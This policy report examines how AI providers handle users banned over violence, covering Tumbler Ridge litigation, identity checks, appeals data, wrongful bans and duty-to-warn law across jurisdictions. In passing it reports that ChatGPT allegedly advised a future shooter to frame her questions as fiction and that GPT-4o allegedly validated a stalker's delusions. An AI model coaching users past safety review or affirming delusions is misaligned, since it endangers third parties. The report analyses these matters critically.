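Asking every new user for a passport or driving licence would burden far more people than any other measure, to catch a few. The hypothetical provider has a million sign-ups a day, ten of them from dangerous people it has banned. It would collect 365 million documents a year to look for 3,650 people, or 100,000 documents for each.

Asking only the people whom a first check flags would cut that to about 368,000 documents a year, or around 120 for each returning user among them. That is a thousandfold improvement, but it is still a lot of identity documents to collect.

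Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, had a much smaller breach. In October 2025 it announced that someone had broken into the systems of an outside company that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The intruders claimed to have far more, which Discord denied. The support company had the photos because it reviewed appeals from people Discord had judged too young. The breach also exposed some users' names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

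The Discord leak came from exceptional cases that people outside the company handled by hand, not from a check on every user. An AI provider that asks only suspicious newcomers for documents would build the same kind of collection. It would hold about five times as many documents as Discord may have lost if it kept them for a year, but about 7,000 at a time if it deleted each one after a week.

After Tumbler Ridge, one lawsuit faulted OpenAI for not verifying users' ages. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that age checks require companies to collect more personal data, now including biometric data such as face scans, which are much more sensitive. She also worried that companies could use the same data to monitor how people use the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner,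 Diane McLeod, said the question of how much information a company needs to verify someone's age "keeps me up at night".

### Does monitoring change what people dare to ask?

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Jim Richberg, a security executive who spoke at the same conference as McLeod, said that more than one in seven North American teenagers take mental health advice from a chatbot every week. Sam Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have legal protection like conversations with a doctor or lawyer do. The civil-liberties argument is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think a stranger may read their words, keep them for years and pass them to the police. This could silence novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, and victims trying to describe an abuser, none of whom is dangerous. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*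 reported that experts were urging caution over privacy soon after the attack, when federal ministers were threatening new legislation.

The best evidence that fear of surveillance deters people from looking things up comes from settings other than AI services. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Views fell by nearly 30%. Interest in terrorism was high that spring after the Boston Marathon bombing, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. But many readers seem to have stopped looking up these subjects even though doing so carried almost no real risk.

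An experiment on medical confidentiality is closer to the chatbot case because it tested a promise with exceptions, which is what a provider makes when it honestly explains when it calls the police. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian teenagers a recording of a visit to a doctor. When the doctor promised confidentiality, about 47% were willing to disclose sensitive matters such as drug use or mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Fewer said they would come back when the promise had exceptions (62%) than when it was unconditional (72%).

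In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that American state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. That is a very large effect for a rule that applies only to people in therapy, so there is reason to doubt the estimate. Still, it is right to worry that reporting can reduce the number of people who reveal a plan in time for somebody to stop it.

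Advocates of stronger safety measures reply that confidentiality has always had limits, and that people still talk to therapists and teachers even though these professionals report serious threats. They add that the children in Tumbler Ridge had no say in how privacy was weighed against safety. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* argues that the ban protected OpenAI while cutting Van Rootselaar off from anyone who might have intervened. On that view, OpenAI had already invaded her privacy by reading her messages, and respecting it afterwards helped nobody. Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, told the conference in March that Canada could protect people from imminent harm in a way that protects privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds".

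Both sides are partly arguing about different measures. People fear strangers reading their messages and police coming to the door. Few would change what they type because a company keeps a scrambled email address after a ban. So the candour argument is strong against low referral thresholds and secret monitoring of large numbers of users, but weak against a short ban list. How a provider describes its practice also matters. In its settlement with the Canadian regulators, OpenAI agreed to tell people using ChatGPT without an account, before they type anything, that it may review their chats, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. This notice is honest, but it may silence some people who need to talk. Explaining how rarely staff read chats, and what leads to a referral, would frighten fewer of them.

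A provider could measure how explaining its referral rules affects what users discuss. It could show a clear explanation to a random half of new users and count how often each group raises subjects such as anger, abuse or self-harm. It would need only totals, not anyone's conversations.

### How to lower the cost

The simplest step is to store ban records separately from everything else. Canada's federal regulator accepted a version of this for old training data, which OpenAI said it had moved to a locked archive that only a few employees could open. The regulator required OpenAI to use the archive only for its stated purpose, keep honouring people's rights over their data, and regularly reconsider whether it still needs each dataset. The same conditions would suit a store of chats that led to bans, because they would stop the marketing department or a team training the next model from using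 those chats.

Limits on access matter most after a notorious case. An investigation listed among OIPC BC's releases found 71 incidents in which 36 healthcare workers snooped on records after the 2025 attack on Vancouver's Lapu Lapu Day festival. Staff at an AI company would be just as curious about the chats of a killer or a celebrity. The software should record who opens a file and why, and somebody outside the safety team should check those records.

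Records need to be deleted automatically when they expire, because nobody has a strong reason to delete old files by hand. A reviewer who wants to keep a record longer should have to write down the new evidence for doing so. The provider can also delete data in stages, starting with the device details, which go out of date as people replace their phones, then the chats, and finally the hashed email address, which reveals the least.

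Suppose the man with the grievance asks OpenAI, a week after his first ban, to delete his data. OpenAI could erase his recipes, photographs and old cover letters within 30 days. It would keep the three weeks of conversations that the reviewer read, including the parts that count in his favour, along with the hashed contact details and the laptop's fingerprint. It would tell him in plain words what it had kept, for how long, and how to challenge that. If he never came back, OpenAI would delete the remaining data after two years. But he does come back, and his former manager reports him, so OpenAI would keep the file until the police and any court had finished with it.

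## How should wrongly banned people be protected?

If OpenAI banned a crime novelist by mistake, it would have the same kind of file on her as on the man with the grievance. Unless a reviewer noticed the error, the company might keep her chapters for two years as evidence that she could hurt someone. AI providers have banned people by mistake, although most of the cases they have admitted involve other rules.

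### Admitted mistakes and unconfirmed complaints

On 5 June 2026 some people lost access to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the updates, shows that the company was still finding affected users about eight hours after it began investigating. OpenAI restored accounts that day but did not publish how many it had suspended.

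People who appealed quickly may have done worse than those who waited. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) described appealing at once, losing, and then hearing from support that nobody could reopen a final decision. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had banned this user a day before the mass error and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. The ban may therefore have been correct, but the employee confirmed that support staff cannot reverse a final decision or start a second review.

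OpenAI made a different kind of mistake on 23 October, when it closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". The researcher had used Codex to study the software on a Samsung television, and lost about $500 of credit along with the account, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese report. Eleven days later log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) quoted an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who called such blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". If a novelist were banned, the cause would probably be similar, because fiction about a murder can look like a plan for one.

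The closures that users reported from 7 November are harder to judge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. One subscriber who paid $200 a month said OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier, and had rejected an appeal within about an hour. The subscriber denied ever having a second account, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). OpenAI's support account told another user it could not discuss individual cases in public, and pointed to the appeal form without explaining the closure.

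第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reported that the accounts most affected by the closures were those registered in bulk, paid for with a shared card or used to resell access to OpenAI's models. Resellers have good reason to pose as ordinary customers, so some of the complaints are probably false. OpenAI has not said that any of these closures was a mistake.

Publicity seems to have helped log4j, whose ban angered well-known programmers. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that prominent people appear to get their accounts back more easily. People banned over violence rarely want to announce that a company thinks they might be murderers, so they depend almost entirely on the appeal process.

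### How often do appeals succeed?

Anthropic has published comparable figures for two years, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 14 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 14 |
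| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 12 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 37 |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. With so many more bans, more innocent people may have been banned, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

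Appeals also leave the number of mistakes very uncertain. Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in early 2026 if everyone it wrongly banned appealed and won, but about 1.2 million if people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because somebody who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could estimate the number by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If they found ten mistakes among 200 bans, the error rate for unappealed bans would be about 5%, give or take three percentage points.

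OpenAI's main transparency page gives no figures for appeals or reversals. The company files a separate report under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that some warnings are counted as suspensions, so those figures don't show exactly how many users were banned.

Large social platforms reverse their decisions far more often. Since the EU's rules took effect, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with YouTube at 10%, TikTok at 46% and the clothing retailer SHEIN at 94%. Many of these cases concern a single post or product listing, which is quicker to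 check than months of private conversation. The wide range suggests that a reversal rate depends as much on what a company removes as on how careful it is.

Independent reviewers have examined very few account bans. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes about six social platforms, received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but the platforms supplied the content at issue in fewer than 150. It overturned the ban in 35% of those cases. In one case, it upheld TikTok's ban on a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

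Maynard also found that outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. This figure isn't a reliable measure of the platforms' judgement, because the Dublin centre rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the content. Including these default rulings, the centre decided against the platforms 88% of the time, compared with 59% when it could read the content.

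### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the novelist's chapter describes a shooting at a real courthouse on a named date, and a reviewer mistakes it for a real plan. OpenAI bans her, calls the police, and warns other AI companies through the kind of exchange described earlier. She shares a laptop with her husband, and the family's card also pays for their adult son's account.

| Where the mistake goes | What happens | What it takes to undo it |
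|---|---|---|
| Her second account, for teaching | OpenAI closes it | Reopening every account that the ban closed |
| Her husband's account | OpenAI links it through the laptop and closes it | A record of which ban caused the closure |
| Her son's account | A reviewer reads his chats because of the card | Removing the note from his file |
| Her accounts with Anthropic and Google | Staff review her chats at a lower level of concern | A withdrawal sent to every company that found a match |
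| The police | Officers visit her and write a report | A written correction, which the police may keep alongside the report |

Restoring her original account fixes none of these by itself. Her husband's appeal could fail even if his reviewer is careful, because he does use the same laptop as someone OpenAI banned for violence. The reviewer would need to check whether he is the banned user and whether that ban was right. OpenAI should therefore record which decision each closure depends on, so that reversing the novelist's ban reopens her husband's account without a separate appeal.

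Users already report closures that spread in this way, although OpenAI has not confirmed these reports. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a customer says that a ban tied to a company's organisation also ended a personal subscription. *Account deactivated after 6 hours* reports that OpenAI immediately locked a second account with the same email domain.

Better enforcement makes wrongful bans harder to escape. With weak account linking, the novelist could open a new account that evening and keep working. The two-check detector in the earlier example would catch about three-quarters of people who tried this, and if it caught her, it would flag her as evading a ban for violence. If she wins her appeal, OpenAI should also clear any record of ban evasion, since it should never have banned her.

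### When an appeal lets a dangerous person back in

An appeal can also restore a dangerous person's account, as may have happened when OpenAI restored the account of Doe's former boyfriend. Suppose 500 people appeal bans for violence, of whom 475 wrote fiction or bad jokes and 25 are dangerous. If a reviewer restores the accounts of 80% of the harmless people and 10% of the dangerous ones, 380 harmless people and two or three dangerous ones get their accounts back.

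If a second, equally accurate reviewer must also agree before anyone gets back in, and the two judge independently, they restore 304 harmless people and on average 0.25 dangerous ones. Adding the second reviewer prevents nine out of ten restorations of dangerous people but keeps out another 76 harmless people. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's decision in half the cases, the expected number of dangerous people restored rises to about 1.4. The second reviewer should therefore read the file before seeing the first one's conclusion.

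The extra 76 people deserve more than a refusal. When the reviewers disagree, a senior specialist could decide, or OpenAI could restore ordinary use while blocking help with weapons and targets. Both reviewers should also answer separately whether the user broke the rule named in the notice and whether anything in the record suggests a danger to anyone, because a user who didn't break that rule may still be dangerous.

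An automated bulk unban is a sensible way to correct one fault that hit many people, but it could also let back in a dangerous person who was banned the same day. In *Got banned from Antigravity for using OpenCode*, a reply on Google's forum announces a system-wide automated unban after people lost access over third-party tools. A repair like this should skip any account that a reviewer had separately closed over violence and send it to a person to check.

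### What a sound appeal needs

Banned users can answer an accusation only if the provider tells them what it is, and OpenAI does not promise to do so. OpenAI says it may reassess a decision on appeal, but it does not commit to doing so or set a deadline. The notice of a ban over violence should name the rule and say whether the company acted on the user's own messages or on a link to another account. With that information, the subscriber in the November reports who denied owning a second account might have been able to explain the link by pointing to a shared card or a second-hand computer.

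Someone other than the person who imposed the ban should decide the appeal. They should read the whole record, which means both sides of the conversations, any linked accounts, earlier appeals and reports from outsiders. Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms only for the last piece of content that led to a suspension. That may be enough to judge a hateful post, but a reviewer would learn little about the novelist from a single chapter.

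Three working days would be a reasonable deadline for deciding appeals against bans over violence. These bans are far rarer than bans for spam or account sharing, so a provider could give their appeals priority. Log4j waited 11 days, and the Dublin centre took 65 days on average. With a three-day limit, the provider would also settle most appeals before the two-week delay on warning other companies ends. The novelist could appeal with a manuscript or a publisher's contract, and in the meantime OpenAI could let her download her work, as Anthropic often does.

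If the provider misses an appeal deadline, the account shouldn't reopen automatically. Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user when a platform fails to send the content within 30 days. That puts fair pressure on the platform in a dispute about a photograph, but in a case about violence, a similar rule could restore a dangerous user's access because of a clerical error. The case should go to a named manager instead, and the provider should publish how many deadlines it missed.

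A company should also reconsider a "final" decision when new evidence appears. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), another thread on the forum, a user says that OpenAI admitted in July that a deactivation was an error and promised to restore access, but never did. Two days after the ban, the user received a message that refused further appeals and described the ban as a warning. The story is unconfirmed, but a company could easily search for cases with contradictory emails. It should also reopen cases on its own initiative when it finds a fault in the system that produced them, even for people who have already lost an appeal.

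An independent body could review the remaining cases if the user agreed to let it read the chats. The platforms' record suggests that an outside reviewer is of little use without the content. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* also notes that the Dublin centre's rulings are not binding. An AI company could promise to give the reviewer the full file and either follow the ruling or publish its reasons for refusing.

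When OpenAI reverses a ban, it should send a correction to everyone it notified, using a list it made at the time. A correction to the police should explain what the reviewers got wrong, because "account restored" alone could leave officers thinking that the customer had merely complained. OpenAI should give the novelist a copy to show any officer who comes back. It should also tell her husband and son that their accounts are clear, without revealing what she wrote.

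### How much can a provider explain?

Providers worry that detailed reasons teach people how to avoid detection. But a user already knows what he wrote, so telling him that the company objected to messages about his former workplace reveals little. The provider can withhold what he doesn't know, such as which phrase triggered the classifier, how high the score had to be, or which detail linked his new account to the old one. A wrongly banned novelist doesn't need those facts to show that she is writing a book.

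A ban based on a link to another banned account is harder to explain, because the evidence that would help an innocent person also shows an evader what to change. The provider could first ask open questions about who else uses the person's computer or payment card. An evader can lie, but a reviewer can compare the answer with both accounts. If the reviewer finds that the accounts may belong to different people, the provider could then name the type of link, such as a shared card or device.

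Some appeals will be hopeless or abusive. Maynard found that large platforms suspended people about 1.65 million times in half a year for manifestly unfounded complaints, almost entirely on YouTube. A provider can limit how often someone appeals, but it should still read new evidence and never treat a failed appeal as a sign that the person is dangerous.

The novelist's next chapter may trigger the same flag even after she wins her appeal, so the reviewer should leave a note that she is writing a crime novel and that two people have checked this. The note must not exempt her from review, since people planning violence can also call their questions fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to do. The note could apply to this book for a year, and reviewers would still check questions that the plot doesn't explain, such as when her own neighbour leaves for work.

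## Does any law require a provider to act after a ban?

OpenAI chose its own threshold for calling the police, appeal procedure and way of looking for banned users who return. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that California law required it to warn the police regardless of its threshold. EU law explicitly requires reporting threats to life, but the duty may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

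### Where the duty to warn comes from

American courts have long held that a person usually has no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. For example, a neighbour who overhears a murder plan and keeps quiet is generally not liable to the victim's family. The best-known exception comes from California.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they held him briefly but released him because he appeared rational. The psychologist's superior then directed staff to take no further action to detain him. Poddar killed Tarasoff two months after telling the psychologist his plan. Her parents alleged that nobody had warned them, according to the California Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*.

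The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", so this duty can override confidentiality.

The parents' claim against the campus police failed. The officers also knew about the threat, but they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. This is a problem for anyone suing an AI provider, because the duty to warn came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and knowing about the danger was not enough.

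Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counted 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only allow it, and four that have not recognised such a duty in any form. California put the duty into statute in 1985. A therapist there is liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

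### Was ChatGPT playing a therapist's part?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, relied on the California rule in a filing on 29 October. He argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a similar responsibility (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs also say OpenAI knew of the danger, since two of its reviewers had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to one of the April suits, which OPB quoted, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".

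On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, which include claims by the British Columbia government and the local school district. In such a motion, defendants argue that the plaintiffs would have no legal claim even if the facts they allege were true. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law. In papers filed on 7 December, the company again denied having the duty of "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

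The point about licences is a good answer to the 1985 statute, which covers only psychotherapists, but a weaker one to the reasoning behind Tarasoff. In 1976 no statute told therapists to warn anyone, and the judges worked out the duty themselves. California's courts have since recognised other special relationships. In 2018, in a case about a student who stabbed a classmate in a UCLA laboratory, the state supreme court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. But UCLA had a relationship with the victim, while OpenAI had none with the children in Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs have to rely on OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar.

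That relationship differed from a therapist's relationship with a patient. ChatGPT may have sounded like a counsellor to her, but the people who decided whether to call the police had never spoken to her, and she had not come to them for treatment. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and asks how a company's moderators could be expected to do better.

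However, OpenAI had an exact record of what she wrote, whereas a therapist works from memory and notes. Lior also argues that a duty to warn should be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because users have weaker rights to confidentiality. If lawmakers gave AI chats the legal protection Altman wants, OpenAI would find it harder to refuse a duty to warn, which limits that protection for therapists.

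The plaintiffs may also have to show that she threatened identifiable people. In 1980 the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against Alameda County over a young offender it had released. He had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without naming one, and he killed a boy within a day of his release. A threat against a particular school would fall somewhere between his threat and Poddar's, which named Tarasoff. The plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar threatened real people, which the chat logs may confirm or disprove.

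In its December papers, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help over 500 times. The company offered these figures to show that ChatGPT had behaved responsibly, but they also help the plaintiffs because they suggest that its software repeatedly detected a problem. Still, some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, and software can refuse a prompt without anyone at the company learning about it.

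Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must persuade a jury that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February. In Poddar's case, the psychologist contacted the police, but they let him go.

The case might also move to British Columbia, which OpenAI has argued is the better place for it. The plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that under B.C.'s wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. If the case moved, the plaintiffs might also be unable to rely on *Tarasoff*. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group, but did not require disclosure.

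### Does banning someone create a duty?

A ban alone is weak evidence that a provider knew of a danger, since a company can close an account for breaking any rule. A duty to warn after every ban would have applied to Anthropic 11.4 million times in the first half of 2026. A reviewer's written recommendation to call the police would be much stronger evidence.

In another case, a widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. The company denies that it could have known about the gunman's plan or that it owed anyone a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose conversations OpenAI's staff had read and argued over.

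A ban could also create a duty under the rule of negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on protecting other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, but generally only if the attempt increased the danger or somebody relied on it. The plaintiffs could argue that closing the account increased the danger because reviewers could no longer see what Van Rootselaar was writing. OpenAI could reply that nobody in Tumbler Ridge had relied on a ban they didn't know about, and that she was no more dangerous after it than before.

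OpenAI probably has the stronger argument for 2025. Future victims may be in a different position, because in a February 2026 letter O'Leary promised the Canadian government better referrals and better detection of banned users who return. A police force could reasonably rely on that. The promise may be less useful to the current plaintiffs, since federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness.

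Treating a ban as proof of knowledge would also give providers a reason to avoid learning about dangerous users. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse. A provider could also keep monitoring but stop recording its reviewers' concerns, or ban people under a vague heading such as "other violations". Either practice would reduce the company's legal risk but leave its users' potential victims less protected.

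### Doe's simpler argument

Doe can rely less on the comparison with therapists because OpenAI's own actions may have added to her danger. In the application for the emergency order, her lawyers, Edelson PC, cite a general California rule that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. They list three failures by OpenAI: it designed GPT-4o in a way that validated delusions, told nobody about the weapons flag although the man's chats named targets, and restored his account and then ignored Doe's report.

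The complaint about restoring the account is the strongest of these, because OpenAI decided to restore it and Doe later told the company exactly who was in danger. OpenAI can answer that the man had begun sending reports about Doe before it banned him. The complaint that OpenAI told nobody about the flag faces the same difficulty as the Tumbler Ridge suits, since it blames the company for staying silent.

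Judge Kahn's order of 13 April does not settle any of this, because a California judge deciding on emergency measures considers both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side. A serious risk of harm can make up for a weaker case.

### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the American government, covers conversations with chatbots just as it covers books and video games. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company expresses itself when it chooses training data and builds guardrails.

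Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Even a book can lose its protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI would not concede that.

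The defence is most useful against the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged Van Rootselaar. It does little against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim doesn't depend on what ChatGPT answered. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida State University case likewise argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct.

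### Can a court order a provider to keep someone out?

Free speech is a more serious concern when a judge, rather than a company, decides who may use a chatbot, because a court order is an act of government. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment specialist, raised this concern in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) on the day Doe's lawyers asked the court to bar the man from ChatGPT. He accepted that OpenAI could choose to cut the man off, since the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies.

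Volokh cited two Supreme Court cases about governments that use private companies to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission pressed distributors to stop selling books it disapproved of. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it. The Court sided with the speakers in both cases.

At the hearing, OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Its lawyers argued that people also use ChatGPT to find information, so barring someone from it for every purpose was too broad. Volokh's research assistant, who attended, did not hear the judge discuss the man's rights. Doe's lawyers had not discussed them in their application either. They wrote that the order would place no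 burden on OpenAI, but did not mention the burden on the user.

He complained mainly about procedure, because the man was not a party to the suit and nobody spoke for him. After the order, he asked in The Volokh Conspiracy whether a court could similarly shut somebody out of Gmail for misusing it.

Judge Kahn's order was much narrower than the North Carolina law in Packingham, which barred thousands of people from many websites, including people who had finished their sentences. The order affected one man's accounts with one company for about three weeks, after police had arrested him for bomb threats and a criminal court had found him incompetent to stand trial. Volokh himself thought that some emergency order of this kind might be justifiable, particularly if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. But this man had not been convicted, and the charges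 against him had been dismissed.

A court could meet the procedural objection by notifying the user and appointing someone to represent him before it extends an emergency order. A victim can also seek a restraining order against the stalker, which makes him a party to the case and can forbid him to harass her by any means. But a restraining order works only if he obeys it, while OpenAI can lock the account itself. Doe needed both the restraining order and the account lock, and she needed OpenAI's records to get the restraining order.

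If judges followed Volokh's reasoning, a state law requiring companies to exclude everyone the police consider dangerous would probably be unconstitutional. A law that regulated how companies enforce the bans they choose to impose would be easier to defend.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the clearest reporting duty. Under Article 18, a company that hosts users' information must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of something that gives rise to a suspicion of a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". The duty also covers crimes that are likely to take place. The company must send all the relevant information it has, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

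Article 18 doesn't mention imminence. If the man with the grievance lived in Lyon and Article 18 applied to his chats, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the French police when it first banned him, even though the specialist did not think the threat was imminent. The article would not have covered Van Rootselaar, because it requires providers to inform the EU countries concerned, and she and her victims were in Canada.

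The duty covers chatbots only if they provide "hosting", which the Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a user's past conversations and uploaded files, which looks like hosting, but OpenAI could argue that it stores them only as a side effect of answering questions. The company already files a transparency report under the Act, but that does not settle how the Act treats private chats.

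The Act also limits how companies ban people. Hosting companies must give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they suspend or close an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, must also give users six months to complain and must not let software alone decide complaints. These rules are firmer than OpenAI's statement that it "may notify" a banned user.

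Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. It does not require them to look for a suspended person's new account. The article also does not cover a user who plans a murder in a private chat, because he publishes nothing.

### Rules in Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks and similar services to reduce illegal content. Section 10 lists "blocking users from accessing the service" among the areas where a company may need to take measures. In June 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, proposed that some services should ban users who share child sexual abuse material and take steps to stop them from returning while the ban lasts. The proposal covers only that offence, and the Act's duty to report material to the authorities is also limited to child sexual exploitation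 and abuse.

Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service or if it searches several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot about killing a manager doesn't count as user-generated content under the Act, because no other user can come across it. In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That would cover the images and text a chatbot produces, but it would not by itself require a company to tell the police about a user.

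Australia's rules come closer to addressing the return of a banned person. The government's Basic Online Safety Expectations include, as an example of a reasonable step for companies, having processes that "prevent the same person from repeatedly using anonymous accounts" for unlawful or harmful activity. The expectations cover chatbots as well as social networks. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can make a company report on how it meets them but can't fine it simply for falling short.

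Australia's binding industry codes and standards deal mainly with child abuse and pro-terror material. Companies that find such material must tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that it is evidence of a "serious and immediate threat" to someone's life or safety. One standard, in force since December 2024, covers generative AI services that can produce the worst kinds of material. This reporting duty would not apply to a user who only asks a chatbot when his former manager gets to work, because his question is neither child abuse nor pro-terror material.

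| Law | Must a company report a threat? | Must it keep a banned person out? | Does it cover a private chat with a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule for therapists | Yes, if the threat is serious and the victim identifiable | No | Undecided |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if it suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | No, though platforms must suspend some repeat offenders | Unclear |
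| UK Online Safety Act | No, apart from child sexual abuse | Ofcom proposed this for child sexual abuse material | Mostly not |
| Australia's codes, standards and expectations | Only if abuse or pro-terror material points to immediate danger | An expectation, without fines | Yes, in part |

### Should lawmakers require reports?

Canada had no general online harms law when the Tumbler Ridge attack happened. The last attempt, Bill C-63, was aimed at social media and died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Ministers threatened new legislation after the attack. The Canadian policy paper that cautions against a reporting-first approach was written for the debate over that legislation and has no legal force.

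In the United States, 21 prosecutors wrote to AI companies on 3 December asking them to refer serious threats, but the letter is not legally binding. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to direct them to crisis services, but it does not require companies to report users who threaten others.

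Members of Congress have proposed broader duties. In 2015 Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to make internet companies report terrorist activity they became aware of, but Congress dropped the idea after the industry and Senator Ron Wyden objected. In 2020 Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which would have made companies report suspicious posts about serious crimes or risk losing legal protection. It did not pass then or when they reintroduced it.

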